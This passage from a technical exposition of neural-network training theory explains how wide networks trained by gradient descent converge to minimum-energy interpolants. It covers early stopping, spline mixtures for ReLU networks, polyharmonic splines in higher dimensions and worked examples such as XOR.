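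Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, derived this form with G(x) proportional to ‖x‖³ in every dimension. This corresponds to a γ with only the 1/‖ω‖^(d+3) term, which comes from changing the output weights. Their networks have initial output weights of order 1/√m instead of a factor 1/√m in front. With one learning rate for all parameters, training then changes the function almost entirely through the output weights.

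In a real network, constant and linear functions have small rather than zero weighted energy, because the exact kernel has a large but finite part at zero frequency. Jin and Montúfar handle this mismatch by first subtracting a suitable linear function from the data, and they argue that the result also holds approximately for the original data.

### Starting from a nonzero output

The theorem does not limit the energy of h_ini, because the minimised quantity is the weighted energy of the change from h_ini. Of the corrections that make the output fit the data, training adds the one with the least weighted energy, which has little power at high frequencies. High-frequency errors in the initial output therefore remain after training.

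Suppose the eight values come from sin x, but the untrained network outputs 0.5 sin 9x. This equals 0.5 sin x at the sample points, so the network already fits half of each value, but with the wrong frequency. Training then adds the least-energy function that fits the other half. The final output has zero training error and contains sin x with amplitude 0.47 and sin 9x with amplitude 0.51, so the unwanted wave has grown slightly from its initial 0.5.

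Zhang and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 neurons and large initial weights on ten samples of sin 4x. When the networks were initialised to output zero, the trained output was much flatter between the points than after an ordinary random start. According to Zhang's lecture slides, *Frequency Principle/Spectral Bias* (2025), the high frequencies of the initial output remain after training from an ordinary start.

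A nonzero start can also help the network recover a target that it would miss from zero. If h_ini already has the target's high frequencies, the required change has little energy. Zhang and colleagues suggest getting such a start from meta-learning, which uses related tasks to prepare a network for a new one.

### Two other descriptions of the same function

In the kernel regime the output is linear in the parameters,

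f(x; θ) = h_ini(x) + ∇f(x)·(θ − θ₀),

with the gradient taken at the initial parameters θ₀. Gradient flow moves θ only along the n gradient vectors ∇f(xᵢ). Any other parameters that fit the data differ from the trained ones by a vector orthogonal to all n of these, or by zero in the case of the trained parameters themselves. Pythagoras' theorem applies again, so training ends at the fitting parameters closest to θ₀. Zhang and colleagues proved this for gradient flow. It also holds for gradient descent with sufficiently small finite steps, which is the version Jin and Montúfar use.

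One can restate this in terms of functions. Let ‖h‖_K be the length of the shortest parameter change that produces the function h in the linear model. This is the norm of the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of K, the space of functions that the kernel can generate. The least movement of the parameters is then the least value of ‖h − h_ini‖_K. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* writes the squared norm as

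‖h‖²_K = Σₖ |hₖ|²/λₖ,

where hₖ is the component of h along the k-th eigenfunction of the kernel and λₖ is the eigenvalue. If K depends only on x − x′, the eigenfunctions are waves, the eigenvalues are the learning speeds γ(ω), and the sum becomes the integral E(h), apart from a factor (2π)^d.

The connection to the parameters is clearest in a linear model with one parameter q(ω) for each frequency ω, where ĥ(ω) = √γ(ω) q(ω). Gradient descent on q changes ĥ at speed γ, because the factor √γ enters once in the gradient and once in the output. The squared length of q is E(h). The wide network behaves like this model, although none of its parameters belongs to a single frequency.

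All three minimisation problems have the same solution, and the kernel formula in the background section already gives it. The Fourier form adds no new solution, but it does give an explicit price for each frequency, 1/γ(ω) per unit of power. For the one-dimensional ReLU network this price is proportional to

ω⁴ / (⟨a² + r²⟩ + ⟨a²r²⟩ω²),

which grows as ω⁴ at low frequencies and as ω² at high ones. One can therefore compare two candidate functions without training a network or inverting a matrix.

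A result from kernel theory agrees with this weighting of high frequencies. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for inputs in the unit cube, the kernel norm of a ReLU network is equivalent to a Sobolev norm of order (d + 1)/2. That norm weights high frequencies by ‖ω‖^(d+1), as the slower-falling term of γ does. But equivalence only means that each norm is at most a constant times the other. Two equivalent norms can have different minimisers, so this result alone does not determine what the network does between the data points.

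### What the theorem needs

The proof needs a fixed kernel, because otherwise the copies of G change during training. The theorem holds only approximately for finite networks. Jin and Montúfar proved that, in their setting, the trained output is within order 1/√m of the minimiser with high probability.

The proof needs the squared loss only to show that the errors decay exponentially. The other losses mentioned in the background section lead to the same end point because training with them still only combines the same n functions. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons on four samples of sin 4x, once with the squared error and once with the fourth power of the error. From the same initial parameters, the two runs gave nearly identical outputs at all 500 test points. Training with the fourth power takes longer to converge because the gradient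 shrinks as the cube of the error.

The inputs must be distinct because no function can take two values at one input. If two identical inputs have the same target, we can drop one. Finally, training must run to convergence, since before that the network's output does not pass through the data.

The theorem holds for any target. Even if the outputs yᵢ come from coin tosses, training ends at the least-energy function through them, although that function has no value as a prediction.

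### Stopping early

At every time t during training, f(x, t) − h_ini(x) is a linear combination of the n copies of G, so the orthogonality argument still applies. Among all functions that match the network's current values at the training points, the network's output is the one whose difference from h_ini has the least energy. Stopping early changes those values, but the output still minimises this energy among functions that fit them.

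To see which values change, we can split the training outputs into patterns across the data points, one for each eigenvector of A. If training starts from zero, it has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−λt/n) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ by time t. For gradient descent with step size α, the fraction after t steps is 1 − (1 − αλ/n)^t, which follows from the filter given in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (2026). Training fits patterns with larger eigenvalues faster, which *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) calls spectral bias.

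Early stopping resembles ridge regression, which minimises the squared misfit plus a penalty ε‖h‖²_K and fits a fraction λ/(λ + ε) of each pattern. The two are usually matched by setting ε = n/t. Jin and Montúfar use a correspondence of this kind to describe the whole course of training as a series of smoothing splines with a shrinking penalty. The correspondence is only approximate. When λt/n = 1, gradient flow has fitted 63% of the pattern and ridge regression 50%. When λt/n = 5, the figures are 99% and 83%.

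Early stopping matches ridge regression exactly if each pattern has its own penalty, λ/(e^(λt/n) − 1), which is close to n/t for slow patterns and almost zero for fast ones. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) uses this "generalized-ridge" interpretation and notes that early stopping and ordinary ridge regression generally give different predictors.

In kernel training without a penalty, the stopping time accounts for all regularisation of the fit at the data points. Between those points, the preference for low energy remains even after infinite training. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (2026) therefore overstates the role of the stopping time when it attributes all regularisation to it.

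Stopping training early helps when the outputs contain noise. Fitting a pattern of unit size adds energy proportional to 1/λ, so fitting noise in the slow patterns adds the most energy. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* shows that stopping at a time that grows as a suitable power of n keeps the expected squared norm of the trained function bounded despite the noise.

### Slow directions

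For two training points a distance δ apart, the kernel matrix has eigenvalues G(0) + G(δ) and G(0) − G(δ). The larger sets how fast the network learns the average of the two target values, and the smaller sets how fast it learns their difference. If G(x) = e^(−|x|) and δ = 0.01, the network learns the difference 200 times more slowly than the average. With the smoother G(x) = (1 + |x|)e^(−|x|), whose transform falls as 1/ω⁴, it learns the difference about 40,000 times more slowly.

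The ratios grow quickly with the amount of data. For 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle, the slowest pattern alternates in sign from one point to the next. If γ(k) = 1/k², it decays about 100,000 times more slowly than the pattern of a single wave around the circle. If γ(k) = 1/k⁴, the ratio is about 30 billion. For the tanh network of the previous section, with a = r = 1 for every neuron, the ratio exceeds 10⁶⁰⁰, and double-precision arithmetic cannot represent the slower rate. A larger learning rate cannot offset a smaller eigenvalue, because the fastest-decaying pattern limits the size of a stable step.

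The limit in the theorem still exists in these cases, but no one can train long enough to reach it if the outputs contain much of the slow patterns. Samples of a smooth target contain very little of them, so a network can come close to its limit long before it starts to fit the slowest pattern. Independent noise with the same variance at every point contains, on average, as much of the slowest pattern as of any other.

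## Calculation: what is predicted between data points in one dimension

In one dimension the learning speed of a wide ReLU network has two terms,

γ(ω) = A/ω⁴ + B/ω², with A = ⟨a² + r²⟩ and B = ⟨a²r²⟩.

We can drop the common factor 1/2L because it scales every function's energy equally and so doesn't change the minimiser. As before, the network starts with zero output and with its breakpoints spread evenly over a wide range.

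Each derivative of h multiplies its transform by iω, so Parseval's theorem turns powers of ω into derivatives:

∫ |h′(x)|² dx = (1/2π) ∫ ω² |ĥ(ω)|² dω, and ∫ |h″(x)|² dx = (1/2π) ∫ ω⁴ |ĥ(ω)|² dω.

The weighted Fourier energy therefore becomes an ordinary integral over x when only one of the two terms is present.

### Straight lines and cubic splines

With B alone, E(h) = (2π/B) ∫ |h′|² dx, so training selects the interpolant with the smallest total squared slope. The data fix the average slope between two neighbouring points, and the integral of the squared slope is smallest when the slope is constant. The minimiser is therefore a linear spline, which joins the points with straight lines. Beyond the first and last points, the function stays constant at the value of the nearest data point, because any slope there would increase the integral.

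With A alone, E(h) = (2π/A) ∫ |h″|² dx, and the minimiser is the natural cubic spline s. Between neighbouring data points, s is a cubic polynomial, and adjacent pieces have the same value, slope and second derivative where they meet. s″ is zero at the first and last data points, and beyond them s continues as a straight line with the same slope.

To show that s is the minimiser, we compare it with another interpolant h. The difference g = h − s is zero at every data point. Integration by parts gives ∫ s″g″ dx = −∫ s‴g′ dx. Since s‴ is constant between neighbouring points, each gap contributes a constant times the change in g across the gap, and that change is zero. Hence ∫|h″|² = ∫|s″|² + ∫|g″|². The last term is zero only if g is a straight line, and a straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere.

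The two splines can differ noticeably on the same data. For outputs 0, 0, 1, 1 at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, the linear spline stays between 0 and 1, while the cubic spline overshoots to 1.125 at x = 2.5. Beyond x = 3, the linear spline stays at 1 and the cubic spline falls by 1/3 per unit. Changing one output affects the linear spline only in the two adjacent gaps, but affects the cubic spline everywhere. With evenly spaced points, the effect on the cubic spline alternates in sign and shrinks by a factor of about 3.7 per gap.

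A network is exactly in the cubic case (B = 0) if all its output weights start at zero or if training changes only the output weights. For the second setting, Williams, Trager and colleagues also obtained cubic splines in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019). The straight-line case is only a limit, because A is positive whenever B is positive.

### Both terms together

With both terms present, the price per unit of power is

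1/γ(ω) = ω⁴/(A + Bω²).

This is close to the cubic-spline price, ω⁴/A, well below the crossover frequency and to the straight-line price, ω²/B, well above it. The crossover frequency, where the two terms of γ are equal, is

ω_c = √(A/B).

The combined penalty is lower than either individual penalty at every frequency, just as two resistors in parallel have less resistance than either one alone.

The closed form from the previous section applies with G(x) = A|x|³/12 − B|x|/2, whose generalised transform is γ(ω) away from zero frequency:

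f∞(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ [A|x − xᵢ|³/12 − B|x − xᵢ|/2] + px + q, with Σᵢ cᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ = 0.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues described this solution as "a specific mixture of linear and cubic splines". In the formula, the |x − xᵢ|³ terms and the straight line px + q form a natural cubic spline, and the |x − xᵢ| terms form a piecewise linear function that is zero outside the data range. Both parts use the same coefficients cᵢ, and in general only their sum passes through the data.

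Between data points the sum is a cubic polynomial, but at xᵢ its slope jumps by −Bcᵢ. So if B is positive, the sum has a kink at every data point where cᵢ is not zero.

### Three points worked out

Take the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The side conditions force the coefficients into the pattern c, −2c, c. The outputs at x = 0 and x = 2 are equal, so p = 0, and two equations remain:

- at x = 0: cA/2 + q = 0;
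- at x = 1: c(A/6 − B) + q = 1.

They give c = −3/(A + 3B) and q = 3A/(2(A + 3B)). Substituting these into the formula and collecting terms gives

f∞(x) = [A s(x) + 3B ℓ(x)] / (A + 3B),

where s is the natural cubic spline and ℓ the linear spline through the three points. Between 0 and 1 they are s(x) = (3x − x³)/2 and ℓ(x) = x, and both are symmetric about x = 1. With more than three points the solution is generally not a weighted average of the two splines.

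At x = 0.5 the linear spline gives 0.5 and the cubic spline gives 0.6875. For A = B = 1 the prediction is a mixture of the two in which the cubic spline has a weight of one quarter, which gives about 0.547. The slope of the mixture falls from 1.125 at x = 0 to 0.75 just before x = 1, then jumps to −0.75. The three curves differ more outside the data. At x = 3 the linear spline gives 0, the cubic spline −1.5 and the mixture −0.375.

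Without the factor 2π, the straight lines have energy 2/B in the pure B case, because the squared slope is 1 over a length of 2. The cubic spline has s″(x) = −3x between 0 and 1, so its energy is 6/A in the pure A case. The mixture has energy 6/(A + 3B). For A = B = 1 this is 1.5, which is less than the energies of the pure B and pure A cases, 2 and 6.

Each spline minimises one of the two pure energies and has infinite energy under the other. The linear spline has infinite curvature energy because of its kinks. The cubic spline has infinite slope energy only because its slope of ±1.5 continues forever outside the data. Between x = 0 and x = 2, its total squared slope is 2.4, which is 20% above the minimum. The two splines therefore differ in slope energy mainly because of how they extrapolate.

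### The opposite of a spline in tension

Numerical analysts combine the same two splines differently, in a spline in tension. It minimises ∫|h″|² + τ²∫|h′|², which suppresses the unwanted bumps of a cubic spline. According to *functions in spline.i*, part of the documentation for the numerical programming language Yorick, the curve between data points is a sum of two exponentials and a straight line, and it becomes the cubic spline as the tension τ goes to zero.

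The tension spline's weight, ω⁴ + τ²ω², is the sum of two penalties, whereas in the network the two learning speeds add. For the tension spline, the ω² term dominates at low frequencies and the ω⁴ term at high frequencies, which is the reverse of the network. The tension spline also has no kinks at the data points.

Stretching the three-point example shows the reversal. Keep the outputs at 0, 1, 0 but set the points a distance Δ apart. In the network's solution, the cubic spline then has the weight

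(ω_cΔ)² / ((ω_cΔ)² + 3).

The values halfway across the first gap, with A = B = 1 for the network and τ = 1 for the tension spline, are:

| Gap Δ | ReLU network | Spline in tension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.501 | 0.687 |
| 1 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
| 10 | 0.682 | 0.555 |

A narrow peak gives nearly straight lines in the network and nearly a cubic spline under tension, while a wide peak does the opposite.

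The weight of the cubic spline depends on how fast the outputs vary, not on how close together the points lie. If many closely and evenly spaced points sample a single wave of frequency ω, this weight is about ω_c²/(ω_c² + ω²), however small the gaps are. Adding more samples of a slowly varying target therefore does not push the network towards straight lines.

### How the initial weights set the crossover

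If a and r are independent, the crossover frequency takes a simple form:

ω_c² = ⟨a² + r²⟩/⟨a²r²⟩ = 1/⟨a²⟩ + 1/⟨r²⟩.

ω_c is high unless both kinds of weight start large. In the two runs from May 2019 described earlier, it was about 19 and 1.2 respectively. Zhang and colleagues used 12 training points in these runs and spread the breakpoints over [−1, 1]. If the training points were evenly spaced over that interval, they would be 0.18 apart. For a single raised output between two neighbours, the three-point formula would then give the cubic spline a weight of about 80% in the first run and 2% in the second.

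Multiplying a ReLU neuron's output weight by ten and dividing its input weight by ten leaves its function unchanged but can change ω_c. If |a| = |r| = 1 for every neuron, then ω_c ≈ 1.4 and the three-point prediction at x = 0.5 is 0.575. If |a| = 10 and |r| = 0.1, then ω_c ≈ 10 and the prediction is 0.682. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) describes a similar effect in trained networks with 10,000 neurons. In the kernel limit, changing the relative scale of the two layers while holding the output scale fixed produced what looked like different cubic splines.

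The rule depends on the parametrisation. If the bias b is independent of the input weight, the formula of Luo and colleagues gives ω_c² = E[r³]/E[a²r], so ω_c depends roughly on the ratio of r to a. Large input weights r then favour the cubic spline, and large output weights a favour straight lines. This is why Luo and colleagues give ⟨r²⟩ ≫ ⟨a²⟩ as the condition for a cubic spline, while the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives ⟨a² + r²⟩ ≫ ⟨a²r²⟩.

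The setting of Jin and Montúfar is an extreme case because their output weights start at order 1/√m. If all weights are uniform on [−1, 1] before this scaling, the same formula gives ω_c² = 1.5m, or ω_c ≈ 122 for 10,000 neurons. The crossover moves to infinity as the network widens, and the limit is a pure cubic spline. (This requires evenly spread breakpoints; with uneven ones, the price of curvature varies with x.)

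The initial weights therefore determine whether a wide ReLU network learns a smooth curve or one with sharp corners, even when the data, architecture and training method are the same. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) also concludes, from experiments on one-dimensional networks, that the initial weight scale determines the type of implicit regularisation. However, straight segments alone do not show that a network is in the kernel regime, because Williams and colleagues find that training outside it also favours linear splines.

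### Levels, slopes and extrapolation

With B alone, only constants are free. Whenever A is positive, all straight lines are free, as in the previous section.

The zero-frequency part of the exact kernel shows how small their cost is in a real network. Multiplied by 2L, the kernel is

G(x − x′) + AL xx′ + (AL³/3 + BL).

If the data cover a range much shorter than L, a constant q has a penalty of about q²/(AL³/3 + BL), and a slope p has a penalty of at most about p²/(AL). For A = B = 1 and L = 10, the penalty is about 0.003 for a constant of 1 and at most about 0.1 for a slope of 1, compared with 1.5 for the three-point curve. Ignoring the penalties on the constant and slope is a good approximation here.

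The match to the natural cubic spline gets worse if the breakpoints barely reach past the data. *Neural Splines* (2020), which uses infinitely wide networks to reconstruct three-dimensional surfaces, gives the one-dimensional kernel for trained output weights and breakpoints spread over [−k, k], which expands to k³/3 + kxx′ + |x − x′|³/12. To apply it to the three-point example, we shift the points so that the middle one lies at 0. Halfway across a gap, the natural cubic spline gives 0.6875. The kernel gives 0.6874 for k = 10, 0.679 for k = 2 and 0.607 for k = 1, where the breakpoints cover only the data range.

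The shortfall comes from the penalty on the constant. If we subtract 1.5 from all three outputs before training and add it back afterwards, the prediction is exactly 0.6875 for every k ≥ 1. The adjustment in Jin and Montúfar's theorem serves the same purpose, and in this example it makes little difference once the breakpoints extend well beyond the data.

Extrapolation depends more strongly on these terms. Suppose the data are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The cubic spline continues with slope 1 beyond the last point, and the linear spline is flat there. If straight lines were free, the mixture would continue with slope 1 for any positive A, however small, so it would not approach the linear spline as A shrinks. The exact kernel removes this oddity. It gives a slope just beyond the data of

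A(2L − 1) / (2AL − 2A/3 + B).

With L = 10 and B = 1, this is 0.93 for A = 1 and 0.16 for A = 0.01. The slope falls to about half that value by x = L. Beyond L the network has no breakpoints, so its output is exactly a straight line. The spread of the breakpoints therefore has a large effect far outside the data points, although it hardly matters between them once it is wide.

### Tanh networks

With tanh as the activation function, γ falls exponentially at high frequencies, so the predicted curve is infinitely differentiable. Luo and colleagues predict and observe a smooth curve under both of the initialisations that gave different splines for ReLU.

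The shape of that curve still depends on the input weights. When the output weights start small and all input weights have the same size r, we can calculate G directly. Averaging tanh(r(x − l)) tanh(r(x′ − l)) over widely spread breakpoints l gives a large constant plus a positive multiple of G(x − x′), where

G(x) = −x coth(rx) and coth = 1/tanh.

This is −|x| for |x| much larger than 1/r, the same shape as in the straight-line case, and it is rounded near x = 0. The network therefore joins the data points by nearly straight lines with rounded corners if the gaps between them are much wider than 1/r. If the gaps are much narrower, the curve bulges more than a cubic spline.

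In the three-point example, the prediction at x = 0.5 is 0.567 for r = 5 and 0.713 for r = 1. As r shrinks further, the prediction approaches 0.75, the value of the parabola through the three points. Far from the data, the output levels off because every tanh neuron does. It settles at −0.14 for r = 5 and at −2.53 for r = 1, whereas the cubic spline of a ReLU network falls without limit.

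## Calculation: what is predicted in higher dimensions

In one dimension, minimising the total squared slope of an interpolant gives straight lines between the data points. In three dimensions, the same method fails because thin spikes have almost no total squared slope. A bump of height 1 and width σ has a slope of about 1/σ over a volume of about σ³, so its total squared slope is about σ, which shrinks as the bump narrows. A function that is zero except for a thin spike at each data point can therefore fit any data with a total squared slope close to zero. We need to check that the weighted Fourier energy of a wide network does not have the same defect before we ask what it predicts between the data points.

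### The critical exponent

Luo, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier-domain Variational Formulation and Its Well-posedness for Supervised Learning*, studied energies of the form ∫ (1 + ‖ω‖²)^(α/2) |ĥ(ω)|² dω, in which the weight on |ĥ(ω)|² grows as ‖ω‖^α at high frequencies. They proved that an interpolant with the least energy exists if α is greater than the input dimension d. If α is less than d, none exists unless all the training outputs are zero.

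Their argument for α < d uses Gaussian spikes of shrinking width. The spike h(x) = e^(−‖x‖²/2σ²) has height 1 and transform (2π)^(d/2) σ^d e^(−σ²‖ω‖²/2). Substituting s = σω gives

∫ ‖ω‖^α |ĥ(ω)|² dω = (2π)^d σ^(d−α) ∫ ‖s‖^α e^(−‖s‖²) ds.

The integral on the right does not depend on σ, so the energy scales as σ^(d−α). When α < d, it goes to zero as the width σ does. To fit the data, we can place one spike at each training point and choose the n heights so that the sum passes through the data. Narrow spikes hardly overlap, so the heights are close to the outputs yᵢ and the total energy still goes to zero. No minimiser exists, because it would need zero energy, and the only function with zero energy is the zero function, which does not fit the data.

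For α > d, a short calculation shows why spikes stop being cheap. Write w(ω) for the price. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, at every x,

|h(x)|² ≤ (2π)^(−2d) ∫ dω/w(ω) · ∫ w(ω)|ĥ(ω)|² dω.

In polar coordinates the integrand of ∫ dω/w falls as ‖ω‖^(d−1−α), so the integral is finite exactly when α > d. In that case, the energy of any function that reaches height 1 has a positive lower bound, however narrow the function is. Since 1/w is the learning speed γ, α > d is equivalent to γ having a finite integral, which was already an assumption of the theorem on the end point of training.

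The two theorems do not cover α = d, but the problem is still ill-posed there because the integral of 1/w diverges, though only logarithmically. The energy of a shrinking Gaussian tends to a positive constant, but spikes that change shape as they narrow can have energies that go to zero. Squared slope in two dimensions is an example of α = d.

Luo and colleagues illustrated the threshold numerically by minimising the energy plus a penalty for misfit, using a finite grid of frequencies. A minimiser always exists on such a grid because the highest frequency limits how narrow a spike can be, so the failure appears as a solution that is nearly zero away from the data. For α < d, they found such solutions in one dimension with one data point (using a million frequencies) and with two, and in two dimensions with four. With α = 10, the solution converged to a curve that is not zero between the points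 as they added frequencies.

They also describe an earlier case of the problem in semi-supervised learning, where only a few of many points have labels. A standard method penalises differences between neighbouring points, but other researchers had observed that it usually becomes ill-posed as the number of unlabelled points grows. One proposed fix uses weights with an exponent greater than d.

### Why ReLU networks clear the threshold

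Leaving out the term from the movement of the input weights, as before, the learning speed of a wide two-layer ReLU network with d inputs is

γ(ω) = A/‖ω‖^(d+3) + B/‖ω‖^(d+1).

The two terms correspond to α = d + 3 and α = d + 1. If B is positive, the second term dominates at high frequencies and α exceeds the threshold by 1. If B = 0, only the first term remains and α exceeds the threshold by 3. In any dimension, halving the width of a narrow spike therefore doubles its energy if B is positive and multiplies it by eight if B = 0.

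The exponent keeps pace with d because the thinning of the neurons' lines of waves, described earlier, adds d − 1 to the one-dimensional exponents of 2 and 4, and the threshold rises by the same amount. (The growing exponent also makes the energy more demanding of the target, which the section on statistical theory takes up.)

Luo, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *An Upper Limit of Decaying Rate with Respect to Frequency*, restate the threshold as a limit on how fast training can learn high frequencies. They call −α the decaying rate, so an upper limit on it is a lower limit on α, and γ must fall faster than ‖ω‖^(−d). For a single data point, the solution has the closed form y₁G(x − x₁)/G(0), where G is the inverse transform of γ. If γ does not fall this fast, its integral diverges at high frequencies, so G(0) is infinite and the output is zero everywhere except at x₁.

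This matters to anyone who tries to learn fine detail faster by flattening γ. Luo and colleagues recommend instead transforming the problem before training so that its high frequencies become low ones.

They prove nothing about deeper networks but believe, by analogy, that these too have α > d in the kernel regime. For kernels that depend only on x − x′, this follows directly from K(x, x) being finite, as it is the squared length of the network's gradient at x. K(x, x) equals (2π)^(−d) ∫ γ(ω) dω, and a power-law γ has a finite integral only if α > d. The condition therefore excludes some speed profiles that one could write down by hand, but every network with such a kernel satisfies it.

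### The interpolant is a polyharmonic spline

In their paper on the learning speed, Luo and colleagues found it hard to match the high-dimensional minimisation problem to any known type of interpolation, since the number of derivatives in the penalty changes with d and need not be whole. The B term alone penalises derivatives of order (d + 1)/2, which is 1 for one input, 3/2 for two and 2 for three. But the minimiser has a simple formula even when the penalty does not, because the closed form requires only G.

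Scaling gives the shape of G. The transform of ‖x‖^p depends only on ‖ω‖, because ‖x‖^p looks the same in every direction. Replacing x by sx multiplies ‖x‖^p by s^p, and it replaces the transform at ω by s^(−d) times the transform at ω/s. The only power of ‖ω‖ consistent with both is ‖ω‖^(−d−p). So ‖ω‖^(−d−1) and ‖ω‖^(−d−3) are, up to constants, the generalised transforms of ‖x‖ and ‖x‖³. Bach (2023), in *On the relationship between multivariate splines and infinitely-wide neural networks*, gives the constants, which are negative for ‖x‖ and positive for ‖x‖³. Apart from an overall factor,

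G(x) = A‖x‖³/(3(d + 1)) − B‖x‖.

For d = 1 this is proportional to the function in the previous section. The exponent of ‖x‖ in each term is α − d, the amount by which α exceeds the threshold. If this exponent were negative, G would be infinite at the origin.

Bach also derives both terms without Fourier transforms. A neuron responds only to v·x, the position of x along the neuron's direction v, so one can average the one-dimensional kernel over all directions. Step-shaped gradients contribute |v·(x − x′)|, whose average is a multiple of ‖x − x′‖. Ramps contribute |v·(x − x′)|³, whose average is a multiple of ‖x − x′‖³. The calculation is exact when the breakpoints are evenly spread over a range that covers the inputs.

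When A is positive, the trained network from a zero start is therefore

f∞(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ [A‖x − xᵢ‖³/(3(d + 1)) − B‖x − xᵢ‖] + p·x + q, with Σᵢ cᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ = 0.

Functions built in this way from powers of the distance to each data point are polyharmonic splines. Jin and Montúfar use this name for their ‖x‖³ formula (the case B = 0). For this formula, they assume that the input weight vectors are uniformly distributed over the unit sphere, and the biases over an interval that reaches at least as far as the outermost training input.

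The side conditions again keep the energy finite, since a single distance term, as *Scale invariant process regression* (2022) points out, has infinite energy.

Numerical analysts studied these splines long before anyone connected them with networks. *Polyharmonic homogenization, rough polyharmonic splines and sparse super-localization* (2012) traces them to work by Harder and Desmarais on functions of two variables. The classical theory fixes a whole number m of derivatives and requires m > d/2, which is equivalent to α > d because m derivatives correspond to α = 2m. The best-known example is the thin-plate spline, which models a bent metal sheet. In two dimensions it has α = 4, while the two ReLU terms have α = 3 and α = 5.

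Polyharmonic splines are still popular for interpolating scattered data. *Linear-cost Polyharmonic Spline Interpolation of Arbitrary Degree* (2026) gives one reason: they are scale-invariant, so nobody has to tune a length scale. The network has this property only if one of its two terms is absent. With both present, the initial weights set a length at which the terms have equal size,

‖x‖ = √(3(d + 1)) / ω_c, where ω_c = √(A/B) as before.

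This length is 2.4/ω_c for one-dimensional inputs and 5.7/ω_c for ten-dimensional inputs. If the input components stay the same size as d grows, typical distances between data points also grow as √d, so the balance between the two terms changes little.

### What changes from one dimension

With B alone, a network with one-dimensional input joins neighbouring data points by straight lines. In two dimensions, the formula gives a curved surface in the limit rather than flat triangles, and the surface does not depend on how the data might be divided into triangles. Each term ‖x − xᵢ‖ is a cone with its tip at a data point. The cone is smooth but curved away from its tip, so the predicted surface has sharp points at the data and no creases between them. A finite ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet along straight creases, so it can approximate this surface only by using many slight creases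 in different directions.

If A is positive, n is at most d + 1 and the inputs are in general position, the prediction is linear. Some function of the form p·x + q then passes through all the data with zero energy in the idealised problem, so the side conditions force every cᵢ to be zero. If n is less than d + 1, several linear functions fit, and the small penalties on slopes and constants in the exact kernel determine which one is predicted.

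### The XOR problem

The smallest two-dimensional example that needs curvature is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem. Its inputs are the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and its output is +1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and −1 at the other two. No linear function fits these values, but the product x₁x₂ fits them exactly and provides a simple comparison.

With the ‖x‖ term alone, symmetry makes the four coefficients equal in size, with the signs of the outputs. They satisfy both side conditions, and p and q are zero. Only one number remains, so

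f∞(x) = −c [‖x − (1, 1)‖ + ‖x − (−1, −1)‖ − ‖x − (1, −1)‖ − ‖x − (−1, 1)‖].

At the corner (1, 1), the four distances are 0, 2√2, 2 and 2, and the bracket is 2√2 − 4 ≈ −1.172. The output there must be 1, so c ≈ 0.854. At (0.5, 0.5), the distances are about 0.707, 2.121, 1.581 and 1.581, so the bracket is about −0.334 and the prediction is about 0.285. The function x₁x₂ gives 0.25 at the same point.

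The same calculation with ‖x‖³ gives 0.301. Because the coefficients follow the same pattern in both cases, the full prediction at any point is a weighted average of the ‖x‖ and ‖x‖³ solutions, with weights proportional to 1.172B and 0.736A respectively. For A = B = 1, the full prediction at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.291.

| Point | ‖x‖ alone | ‖x‖³ alone | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.285 | 0.301 | 0.25 |
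| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.834 | 0.849 | 0.81 |
| (3, 3) | 0.39 | 3.74 | 9 |

Inside the square, the initial weights hardly affect the prediction. All three functions are zero on both axes and have the correct sign in each quadrant, so they classify every point inside the square the same way. Outside the square, their values quickly diverge. With ‖x‖ alone, the output has a sharp peak at the corner (1, 1). From there it falls at a rate of 1.21 per unit of distance towards the centre and 0.5 per unit directly away from the centre, and it returns to zero far from the data. With ‖x‖³ alone, the output keeps growing along the diagonal, roughly in proportion to the distance.

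Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the XOR problem, and the section on simulations compares the networks' outputs with the frequency model. That model omits part of the effect of moving the input weights, which may not be small here because the corners have length √2. We can calculate the omitted part for a network of the form aσ(w·x + b) in which b is independent of w and the steps dominate. Including this part multiplies each distance ‖x − xᵢ‖ by 1 + x·xᵢ, and the large constant in the kernel cancels for these four outputs. This lowers the prediction at (0.5, 0.5) from 0.285 to 0.256, a larger change than switching between the two splines would make, and raises the prediction at (3, 3) from 0.39 to 2.55.

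## Other derivations: where frequency is the right measure and where it is not

In one dimension, we can derive the curvature penalty without Fourier transforms by counting kinks. This derivation also covers networks with unevenly spread breakpoints, for which no single learning speed γ(ω) exists.

### Curvature weighted by breakpoints

Suppose that training changes only the output weights. If a neuron has input weight size r, raising its output weight by δ changes the slope of the output by rδ at the neuron's breakpoint. The curvature h″(x) is the change of slope per unit length, so it can come only from neurons with breakpoints near x. Training minimises the sum of δ² over all neurons, and the cheapest way to produce a given curvature is to change each output weight in proportion to r. The total cost is then

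∫ h″(x)²/ζ(x) dx, with ζ(x) = p(x) E[r² | breakpoint at x],

where p is the density of breakpoints. Curvature is cheap where many neurons with large input weights switch on.

Jin and Montúfar proved that a wide ReLU network approaches the interpolant that minimises this integral between the outermost data points. Their output weights start so small that, with one learning rate for all parameters, training changes the network's output almost entirely through those weights. In the linearised network, the other parameters' effect on the output is of order 1/m. The theorem also requires input weights and biases with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the linear adjustment of the data mentioned earlier. In *Implicit Biases*, Montúfar (2024) states a version for networks with skip connections, and this version does not need the adjustment.

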